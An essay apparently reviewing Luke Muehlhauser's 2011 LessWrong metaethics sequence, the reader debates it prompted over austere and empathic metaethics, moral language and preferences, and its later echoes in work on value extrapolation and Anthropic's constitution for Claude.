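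David Hume complained that writers slide from "is" to "ought" without explanation. Muehlhauser wanted the speaker to supply the explanation. "You ought to do X" might mean that X tends to maximise well-being, or that the speaker's own motives would favour X after extrapolation, as in CEV. Either way it becomes a factual claim. He argued that whatever people really mean by "ought", the word either refers in the end to the world of maths and physics, which bridges the gap between "is" and "ought", or refers to nothing. In a footnote he acknowledged that this assumes reductionism, roughly the view that everything real comes down to what maths and physics describe. In a brasher earlier version of the section, he wrote that people who make "ought" claims are talking either about "the world of is" or about "the world of is not", and that the latter didn't interest him. He rewrote it after a reader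 dismissed this as "glib word-play".

Another reader found a missing premise. Suppose Ann wants to lose weight and would do so by eating less. It follows that she ought to eat less only if she ought to get what she wants. Muehlhauser could answer that someone who says she ought to eat less means only that eating less would work. But then the conclusion just restates one of the facts, and he hasn't drawn a moral conclusion from them. A third reader proposed a fair test, that a translation should be true whenever the original is, and said that most of Muehlhauser's fail it. Stealing a colleague's lunch might well satisfy your hunger, but it still wouldn't be true that you ought to steal it.

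Muehlhauser said that whether the theory counts as moral realism depends on the meaning of "realism". It is realist in that moral claims, once translated, are about real facts, just as there really is sound on either Albert's or Barry's definition. But no single set of facts is the one true morality, and the theory may leave no room for universally binding rules, so in that sense it is anti-realist. He compared this with the philosopher Richard Joyce's suggestion that a moral naturalist and an error theorist might accept all the same facts and differ only over whether anything in the world is close enough to what people mean by "value" to deserve the name. David Lewis, whom Joyce quotes, thought the choice "mainly a matter of temperament".

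### Three objections

A newcomer posting as asr thought the austere metaethicist was "mostly missing the point". People, asr argued, routinely disagree about whether an act is moral and sometimes change their minds after talking about it, often without ever having a clear definition. As examples, asr gave the Americans who turned against slavery in the 19th century and those who turned against official racism in the 20th.

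Muehlhauser agreed that many speakers have no definition in mind. He said he was picturing someone who asks what they ought to do, and a second person who can't answer without knowing what the question means. Another reader defended him, arguing that people's values partly overlap. For example, evidence that an embryo is a distinct human organism may persuade people who value every human organism, but not those who care about sentience. asr accepted this but noted that the same is true of taste in music, and had hoped for a theory about morality in particular.

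asr also complained that Harris's "well-being" and Railton's "non-moral goodness" were nearly as contentious as the words they replaced. Muehlhauser said he didn't have the space to unpack them in a post that was already long. asr then asked him to use a future post to work one hard question through to the end. The law, asr added, couldn't do without phrases such as "unjust enrichment", and keeps them loose partly so that unscrupulous people can't exploit the exact wording. These comments seriously damage the comparison with sound. Someone who comes to believe that slavery is wrong has not just adopted a new meaning of "wrong". They do less damage to Muehlhauser's narrower claim that definitions help when people are talking past each other, and asr largely granted it.

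Will Sawin replied at length on 9 June in the LessWrong post "A Defense of Naive Metaethics". He argued that claims about what people should do don't reduce, by definition, to claims about the physical world. For example, a woman might know how many lives a donation would save, how she would feel afterwards and what a wiser version of herself would choose. When she concludes "so I ought to give", she seems to be deciding what to do rather than adding another fact to those she already knows.

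Muehlhauser accepted part of this. He suspected that a stipulated definition of "ought" never matches what people mean by it, but he saw nothing wrong with using one as long as everybody knew that. He thought Sawin's idea that humans have a mental module devoted to "ought" was implausible after thirty years of psychology and neuroscience. But Sawin could be right about meaning even if the brain contains no such module. Sawin's objection works against the austere definitions as accounts of ordinary moral language. "Ought" could still refer to natural facts, though, since two expressions can refer to the same thing without sharing a definition. As another commenter observed, people discovered that Gregor Mendel's hereditary "factors" were stretches of DNA without having to work out what he meant by the word.

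Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, drew the clearest concession from Muehlhauser with an objection in the comments on *My Intentions for My Metaethics Sequence*, posted on 30 August. Dai thought that moral words might all refer to some shared concept of "normativity", and that Muehlhauser was wrong to assume reductionism before finding out what the words meant. He said that people who argue about realism disagree about the intended meaning of "morality", and that Muehlhauser had replaced their question with one "which nobody is particularly interested in". Muehlhauser answered that he had tried to be clear that he hadn't dissolved the question people were really asking, only some debates that he saw some people having.

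### Empathic metaethics

Muehlhauser had already described what was missing through the example of Alex, who wants to do what is right but doesn't know exactly what she means by "right". The austere metaethicist tells her only that she has failed to ask a coherent question. An "empathic metaethicist" would try to work out what in her mind had produced the question and answer it on that basis.

Albert and Barry can choose a definition of "sound" and get on with their work. Muehlhauser wrote that moral words are different because they are about what we want, which we often don't know. If someone re-engineered the world to fit our current best guess, we probably wouldn't get what we really want. He therefore thought that building a Friendly AI required empathic metaethics.

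One reader wondered how a theory that allows many meanings could also say that moral terms are about what we want, which looks like a single meaning. Another asked Muehlhauser to suppose that he had a complete account of the brain and a full trace of the events that lead someone to ask a moral question. "Then what?" the reader asked, and could only guess that Muehlhauser would use his existing moral judgement to decide what to make of the trace. This is a serious difficulty, because a trace of Alex's thoughts would include her prejudices and mistakes along with her ideals, and we couldn't tell from the trace alone which were which.

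### The unwritten posts

In a comment on *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, Muehlhauser had laid out three stages for the sequence. He would clear up mainstream metaethics, then report progress that a few people, mostly at the Singularity Institute, had made on Yudkowsky's approach but never written down, and then state the open problems so that others could work on them. By August he regarded the first stage as done. Some readers believed he was keeping a breakthrough secret until the end of the sequence, so he explained that he had none. He now hoped to finish with something like the Polymath Project, in which mathematicians solve problems together online.

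In November he published *Metaethics: Where I'm Headed*, which promised eight more posts. Four would summarise cognitive science: how far human thought is metaphorical, why people don't share concepts in the way some philosophy requires, how people form moral judgements, and how the brain's separate systems for habits and goals feed into choice. The other four would belong to the main sequence:

- "Where Value Comes From" would explain value as something like the atom, which didn't always exist and is made of smaller parts, but is real.
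- "The Great Chasm of the Robot's Rebellion" would argue that people can rebel against the genes that built them and pursue their own goals, but that when they look inside they find "spaghetti code" and no consistent set of goals to pursue.
- "Value Extraction" would review methods from economics and AI for inferring what people want.
- "Value Extrapolation" would review ways of working out what people would want after learning more and reflecting longer. Muehlhauser expected to report mostly failures.

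The sequence's page, *No-Nonsense Metaethics* (2017), lists the four posts Muehlhauser had published by June 2011 and the closing post, but none of the eight titles. He had said that most of the background summaries would be outside the sequence, and he published the one on metaphor separately, as "Living Metaphorically". The four main posts were supposed to be in the sequence, but they are missing from it.

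At the time, Muehlhauser's only explanation was that he had other work. In August he said several projects had priority over a post on the psychology of concepts, and in November he said progress was slow because of "many other projects". He also felt he had to change some readers' minds about how concepts work before he could go on. When someone asked about desirism, he said he had run out of energy before explaining it properly on his podcast, and hoped the same wouldn't happen to the metaethics sequence. In 2017 he wrote that he "never got around to" the posts on empathic metaethics.

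### Two papers on extrapolation

Some of the planned material went into papers. Muehlhauser and Helm asked LessWrong readers for comments on a draft of "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a chapter for the book *The Singularity Hypothesis*, and had a preprint ready by the end of March 2012. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) start from the proposal that an AI should want what we want before it becomes too capable to control. They use thought experiments and research on motivation, moral judgement and the brain to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. They recommend ideal preference theories as a promising approach. These theories define what is valuable by what people would prefer under better conditions.

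Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson discussed these theories in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). An ideal advisor theory holds that what is good for you is whatever a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would advise. Philosophers had found problems with this. David Sobel, for example, worried that such an advisor might be as horrified by your ordinary life as you would be by severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead. One reader suspected that this reaction came from loss aversion, the human tendency to feel a loss roughly twice as strongly as an equal gain.

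Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish ideal advisor theories from CEV. An ideal advisor theory is an account of what value is, so its defenders have to accept whatever the advisor says. CEV is meant as a practical way of finding out what people value, so its designers could treat a strange verdict as a sign that the method had gone wrong. That makes the objections less damaging to CEV but doesn't remove them, because the designers would still need a way to recognise a bad verdict.

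### Moral judgement as a forecast

By 2017 Muehlhauser was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and had written a long report for it on which beings deserve moral concern. In December he adapted a section of that report into the sequence's closing post, "Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics". He wrote that when he judges whether a fish, for example, matters morally, he thinks he is forecasting what his values would be if he learned more true facts, had more time to consider moral arguments, and so on. He doesn't think he is perceiving an objective truth or merely expressing how he feels today.

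To make this a real forecast, he describes a specific, though extremely unlikely, future. Someone scans his brain, runs it as a computer program and makes thousands of copies. Some copies live together in a virtual world, and others live alone. They run thousands of times faster than a biological brain, so they have a long time to learn, to have experiences in different orders and to argue with copies of people who hold other values. Eventually they discuss which values seem best and explain to him what they think he should value, though he can ignore their advice.

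Muehlhauser's present intuitions are his main evidence about what the copies would say, but he treats them as noisy data. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who compared moral theorising to drawing a curve through scientific measurements. A curve that passes through every point will usually predict badly because it fits the errors too. A simple line drawn without regard to the points will miss real patterns. Likewise, some of his intuitions come from his principles and some from what he calls error processes, such as a built-in disgust at spiders that he doesn't endorse. To find more of these error processes, he would ask how he might feel about a practice if he had been born in another century or had been more prone to depression.

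He would also look at how values tend to change. People have extended moral concern to more beings as human knowledge has grown, which might suggest that his own concern would keep widening as he learned more. He considers this very weak evidence, because so much else changed over the same period.

The comparison with measurement is less secure for Muehlhauser than for Beckstead, who assumed there was a moral truth that intuitions could get wrong. For Muehlhauser, an intuition is mistaken only if his copies would reject it, and nobody can ask them. He proposed to practise on forecasts he could check, such as what he would think about a case in two months. That could show whether he is good at predicting his changes of mind over such a short period, but it would be little evidence of what he would think after ages of reflection. The method also doesn't decode the processes that produced Alex's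 question, which he had promised to do in 2011. It would give her an estimate of what she would come to value, but she could still ask why that makes it right.

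## How did readers receive the post, then and later?

*What Is Metaethics?* has 46 points on LessWrong (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) and 562 comments. Three months earlier, lukeprog (2011) had posted *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?*, which asked readers to explain that theory and reached 51 points and 375 comments. *What Is Metaethics?* was about as popular but started a longer argument. Much of that argument was about whether morality is anything more than what people want, and had little to do with the post's survey of metaethics.

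Readers who judged the post as a whole disagreed about whether it was useful. Nesov, who had expected the sequence to go wrong, asked what the post was for. He thought Muehlhauser had explained the ideas too briefly for anyone to get a feel for them, and that they came across as "crazy/simplistic" and sorted into strange categories. He granted that the opening addressed the question in the title. Muehlhauser joked that his posts would now feel naked without Nesov complaining that they weren't book-length. If Nesov found mainstream metaethics bizarre, he said, "welcome to a diseased discipline." He said he had little interest in fitting his own views into the usual categories and only wanted to illustrate what the subject was like.

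Scott Alexander, later well known for his blog Slate Star Codex, wrote that the post covered at least as much as a month of his college moral philosophy classes and left him surer that he understood the terms. A student then taking a metaethics class thanked Muehlhauser for summarising all of it. Alexander's comment then got more points than the post, and he asked why people who agreed that Luke had done a good job weren't upvoting Luke. Another reader plausibly suggested that the post might have drawn downvotes from critics who didn't vote on the comments. For example, if 18 people upvote a post and 10 downvote it, it has 8 points, but a friendly comment gets 9 if half of the post's admirers upvote it and the critics ignore it. The post could therefore have received a fair number of downvotes despite its 46 points.

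Alexander and Nesov were probably both right. The post is a good way to learn the vocabulary, but a sentence or two on each view doesn't show why anybody would hold it. Several readers finished it still unsure what metaethics was for. One reader saw the point of applied and normative ethics but not what was left for metaethics. Another asked whether any real-world test could show which cognitivists were right and, if not, what use it was to describe their thoughts.

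Another reader felt that the text broke off, like a concerto that stops after the soloist's last cadence without the orchestra coming back in, and asked whether Muehlhauser had intended this. Muehlhauser had written that he wouldn't try very hard to fit his own theory into the categories he had just described. A reader teased him that most philosophers do the same, putting everyone else on a chart and maintaining that their own position is too nuanced for it.

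### Is morality more than preference?

Before finding LessWrong, one commenter had thought morality was "useless hogwash". They then saw people who cared about clear thinking discuss it there and supposed there must be something to it, but they had not yet seen an argument that justified using any moral terms.

XiXiDu and NMJablonski argued at length for a view of this kind, holding that talk of morality adds nothing to talk of preferences. If Ann says that eating meat is wrong, for example, she would rather people didn't eat it, and the word "wrong" only makes her preference sound more authoritative than it is. The view is simple, and its defenders can fairly ask anyone who disagrees what is missing from a complete account of what everybody wants and how strongly they want it.

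This view seems to leave out disagreement. If Ann says that eating meat is wrong and Bob says that it isn't, then on this view each is reporting a preference, and both reports can be true, just as they could be if Ann said she liked jazz and Bob said he didn't. Yet Ann and Bob think that at most one of them is right. A sceptic can reply that they're mistaken about this, but that changes the claim from a description of ordinary moral talk to a proposal that people replace it with talk of preferences. Joshua Greene defended something like this proposal in his doctoral thesis, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality*. Another reader of the post asked Muehlhauser to classify the thesis and guessed that it was non-cognitivist. It is closer to error theory, because Greene argues that people do mean to state moral truths, that there aren't any, and that we would get on better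 if we stopped talking as though there were.

Peterdjones replied to the sceptics that some wants are themselves wrong. People do say this, even about their own wants, as when a man wants revenge and thinks that he shouldn't want it. But the sceptics can say that he also has a stronger or more settled preference not to be vengeful. To answer them, Peterdjones would need a want that was wrong even though nobody, including the person who had it, preferred that it didn't exist. Plenty of people believe there could be such wants, but a sceptic would deny it, so the disagreement would remain.

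His other point, that a rough everyday meaning is enough to begin an inquiry, was a better answer to the sceptics, who wanted a definition of morality before they would discuss it. Inquiry usually does begin that way. People studied heat, life and disease for centuries before anyone could define them well, and the good definitions came out of the research.

Eugine_Nier made a related comparison between the demand for a reductive definition of morality and the same demand made of physics. A physicist who had to define every basic term in words from outside physics would never get started, yet nobody concludes that physics is empty. So the lack of a reductive definition can't by itself show that moral talk is empty. However, physicists can do without definitions of their basic terms because they make predictions that other people can check. Someone who says that revenge is wrong has no equivalent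 check to offer, and that was a large part of what worried the sceptics.

Perplexed, who had also corrected Muehlhauser's wording about magnets and chimpanzees, offered the sceptics a definition of morality as a fair bargain that governs punishment and reward. People who live together agree, in effect, on which acts to punish and which to reward, because everyone does better with such an agreement than without one. Unlike the sceptics' view, this definition explains why people say "that's wrong" rather than "I don't like that". Calling an act wrong invites others to join in punishing it, and they have a reason to do so only if the rule benefits them too.

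The word "fair" is a problem for Perplexed's proposal because it looks like a moral term. Game theorists have mathematical definitions of a reasonable bargain. In John Nash's, for example, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get with no deal. But under Nash's rule, a party who can credibly threaten to hurt the others if talks break down gets better terms, and most people wouldn't call that fair. A bargain also protects only those who have something to bargain with, so animals and very young children would depend on the goodwill of others. The proposal is a plausible account of why societies have moral rules, but a less plausible account of what people mean when they say that cruelty to animals is wrong.

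Muehlhauser's survey did little to cause the dispute. He hadn't defended any of the positions in it, and the same people could have had the same argument under almost any post about ethics. But he may have made the dispute worse by leaving out subjectivism, which the sceptics' view resembles. They couldn't find their own position in the survey or see the standard objections to it. Their demand for a definition was also like that of the austere metaethicist, whom Muehlhauser introduced five weeks later. The demand settled nothing in this thread, and commenters also argued about whether anyone had to supply a definition.

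Elsewhere on LessWrong, another reader wanted the site to avoid ethics as it avoided politics, arguing that most of the "science" of ethics was post-Christian nonsense. This reader also distrusted anyone who discussed ethics without having understood Nietzsche. Someone replied that the "meta" in metaethics makes it separable from moralising, because one can ask what people mean by their moral judgements without making any. An ethicist who had read Nietzsche said that understanding his work wasn't a prerequisite for discussing ethics.

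### The leftover questions

Confusion about what metaethics was for soon led to a separate post, *What are the leftover questions of metaethics?* by cousin_it (2011). He copied out Muehlhauser's list of questions, from what moral language means to whether it makes sense to talk about moral progress, and wrote that most of them made no sense to him. He imagined a "morality core" in his brain, a black box that produces moral intuitions and that he can't easily change. He thought evolutionary psychologists could explain how it got that way. He also considered Nesov's suggestion that there might be no single core, and that the name might cover all the different motives a brain can produce. A programmer could implement either version, so he thought only factual questions remained, such as how people's cores differ and how compelling their intuitions are. He asked what problem metaethics was supposed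 to solve.

The best answer started from the word "compelling" and compared ethics with logic. Modus ponens is the rule that lets you infer B from "A" and "if A then B". If psychologists discovered that quoting Justin Bieber persuades people more reliably than modus ponens does, logicians would still call the appeal to Bieber a fallacy. In the same way, this reader argued, metaethics is worth studying only if it lets us say that some moral arguments are better than others, however many people they convince, and explain why. Which arguments should move people is a real question, and cousin_it's list of factual questions doesn't include it. A complete description of everyone's morality core wouldn't answer it, because it would only show which arguments do move people.

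Others objected that the comparison fails because, as one reader put it, "with logic, we already know what we want. With morality, we don't." They argued that we want correct inferences and modus ponens gives us them, but that it is unclear what it would mean for a moral argument to work.

Someone else asked what makes modus ponens better than an appeal to authority, if not its persuasiveness. The reader who had drawn the comparison tried three answers and wasn't satisfied with any of them:

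- Logic might be like Euclidean geometry, which fits the world fairly well and improves on our instincts while staying close enough to them for us to accept it.
- It might stand above experience altogether, since we never respond to a bad result by changing the rules of logic and always blame the premises instead.
- It might be a code of conduct. We agree to persuade each other only by logic, and we embarrass people we catch using anything else.

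Another suggestion was that modus ponens is reliable because of what "if" and "then" mean. On this view, someone who rejects it is playing a different game, like a chess player who moves knights as if they were queens. The reply used "tonk", a word philosophers invented for the purpose. Its rules allow you to infer "A tonk B" from A, and to infer B from "A tonk B". So from "grass is green" you can infer "grass is green tonk the moon is cheese", and from that, "the moon is cheese". The rules for "tonk" are as conventional as the rules for "if", but anyone who followed them could prove anything, so convention alone doesn't make a rule of inference good.

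The "tonk" example is also relevant to Muehlhauser's later use of stipulated definitions, although nobody in the thread applied it to him. People can stipulate any meaning they like for "good", but some of the resulting rules for using the word will be bad ones to live by, and we can't identify those from the stipulation alone.

One reader's answer came close to the idea of value extrapolation. The reader suggested that a correct proof differs from a flawed one in how well belief in it survives criticism. Pointing out the flaw in a flawed proof can easily change the mind of someone who accepted it, but a false claim of error is much less likely to change the mind of someone who accepted a correct one. A good moral argument could then be one that people still find convincing as they learn and reflect more. This is attractive because it gives the question of which arguments are better an answer.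 But it works for proofs because mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing, and moral reflection might lead people to different conclusions.

Another reader asked cousin_it what answer he got from his morality core about how to rearrange the universe. The reader's own answer was only that it didn't know, but that he should be sure to do it right. cousin_it said he got the same answer, and blamed a lack of imagination rather than a lack of philosophy. He gave the example of a village girl who goes to New York to buy dresses and may not know what she wants until she sees what is in the shops. He didn't claim that his core could rank any two scenarios, only that he could arrange the universe into something he would confidently call "pretty good". The example explains some moral uncertainty well, but it is less helpful in explaining why people who know all the details of a hard case still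 can't decide. The reader reminded cousin_it that LessWrong had been discussing such cases for years.

Some replies were blunter. One compared cousin_it to a person who answers "How do living things work?" with "Atoms!" cousin_it complained that he kept writing questions and people kept reading them as positions, and asked, "Why oh why can't people just answer directly?" A defender pointed out that someone who already knows about atoms can sensibly ask which questions about life are left, and expect an answer like "which amino acids do living things use?" Another reader told cousin_it that he found the questions pointless because he already had an answer, which sounded like subjectivism, and that this was no reason to dismiss them for everyone else. This last reply seems right. The claim that moral intuitions are the outputs of a brain is compatible with nearly every view in Muehlhauser's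 survey, but the further claim that there is nothing for those outputs to be right or wrong about is a disputed metaethical position.

One commenter put the problem more exactly, asking how anyone could compellingly demonstrate that moral language translates into non-moral terms with nothing important left over. A second proposed that people stop using moral words for a week and see whether they found anything they couldn't say. The first said they had often done this, but that it never convinced people who thought something was missing. The second then suspected the first of sneaking moral connotations into supposedly non-moral words, and the experiment can't settle much if both sides can explain away the result.

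Readers continued the preference dispute here too. One defined moral language as a "convoluted, covert and self-delusional way" of saying how you want others to behave. The most original reply was that this impression comes from a biased sample. On an ordinary street, people behave peacefully without discussing morality because everyone knows how to behave. People discuss right and wrong in the rare cases where the answer isn't clear, and then each side argues for the answer it wants, as lawyers do in court. So moral talk would sound like manipulation whatever morality was. The reply removes one reason for being a sceptic, though it isn't evidence that there are moral facts.

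Muehlhauser replied by praising cousin_it's "admirable tendency to be confused by things that are confused". He said the sequence would dissolve most of the standard questions and then explain the difficult ones that remained. This was what cousin_it had asked for, but Muehlhauser stopped writing the sequence before he got to most of the difficult questions.

### After 2011

The post's later influence looks modest. The sample questions on LessWrong's reference page, *Metaethics*, include "Are moral judgments objective or subjective, relative or absolute?" and "Do moral facts exist?" Both appear word for word in Muehlhauser's list. The second is common enough that the match could be a coincidence, but the first probably came from him. The same page links to a post "by Luke" meant to clarify Yudkowsky's metaethics. This is almost certainly not *What Is Metaethics?*, which doesn't discuss Yudkowsky's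 theory. A dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum borrows his example of the falling tree and the meaning of "sound", but that example comes from the next post in the sequence.

In 2025, Wei Dai was still complaining that the field of AI safety had inherited the belief that metaethics was solved. He was criticizing Yudkowsky. The criticism applies less to Muehlhauser, who had wanted other people to check Yudkowsky's theory.

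By then, companies had to decide whether to tell real AI systems what "good" meant. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude, describing how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic says that by words such as "good", "wise" and "ethical" it generally means whatever they normally mean, with whatever status the true metaethics gives them. It acknowledges that ethics may turn out to depend on culture or attitudes, or to be indeterminate or confused, and doesn't try to resolve this. It asks Claude to treat moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open empirical ones.

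This is the opposite of the austere metaethicist's procedure and much closer to what Peterdjones said in the thread about starting from a rough everyday meaning. It also avoids the danger that Anthropic might write down a wrong definition of "good" and get an AI that followed it faithfully. Muehlhauser worried about the same danger, but he also argued that moral words have no single normal meaning. If he was right, an instruction to be good in the ordinary sense leaves Claude to choose among several senses whenever they conflict.
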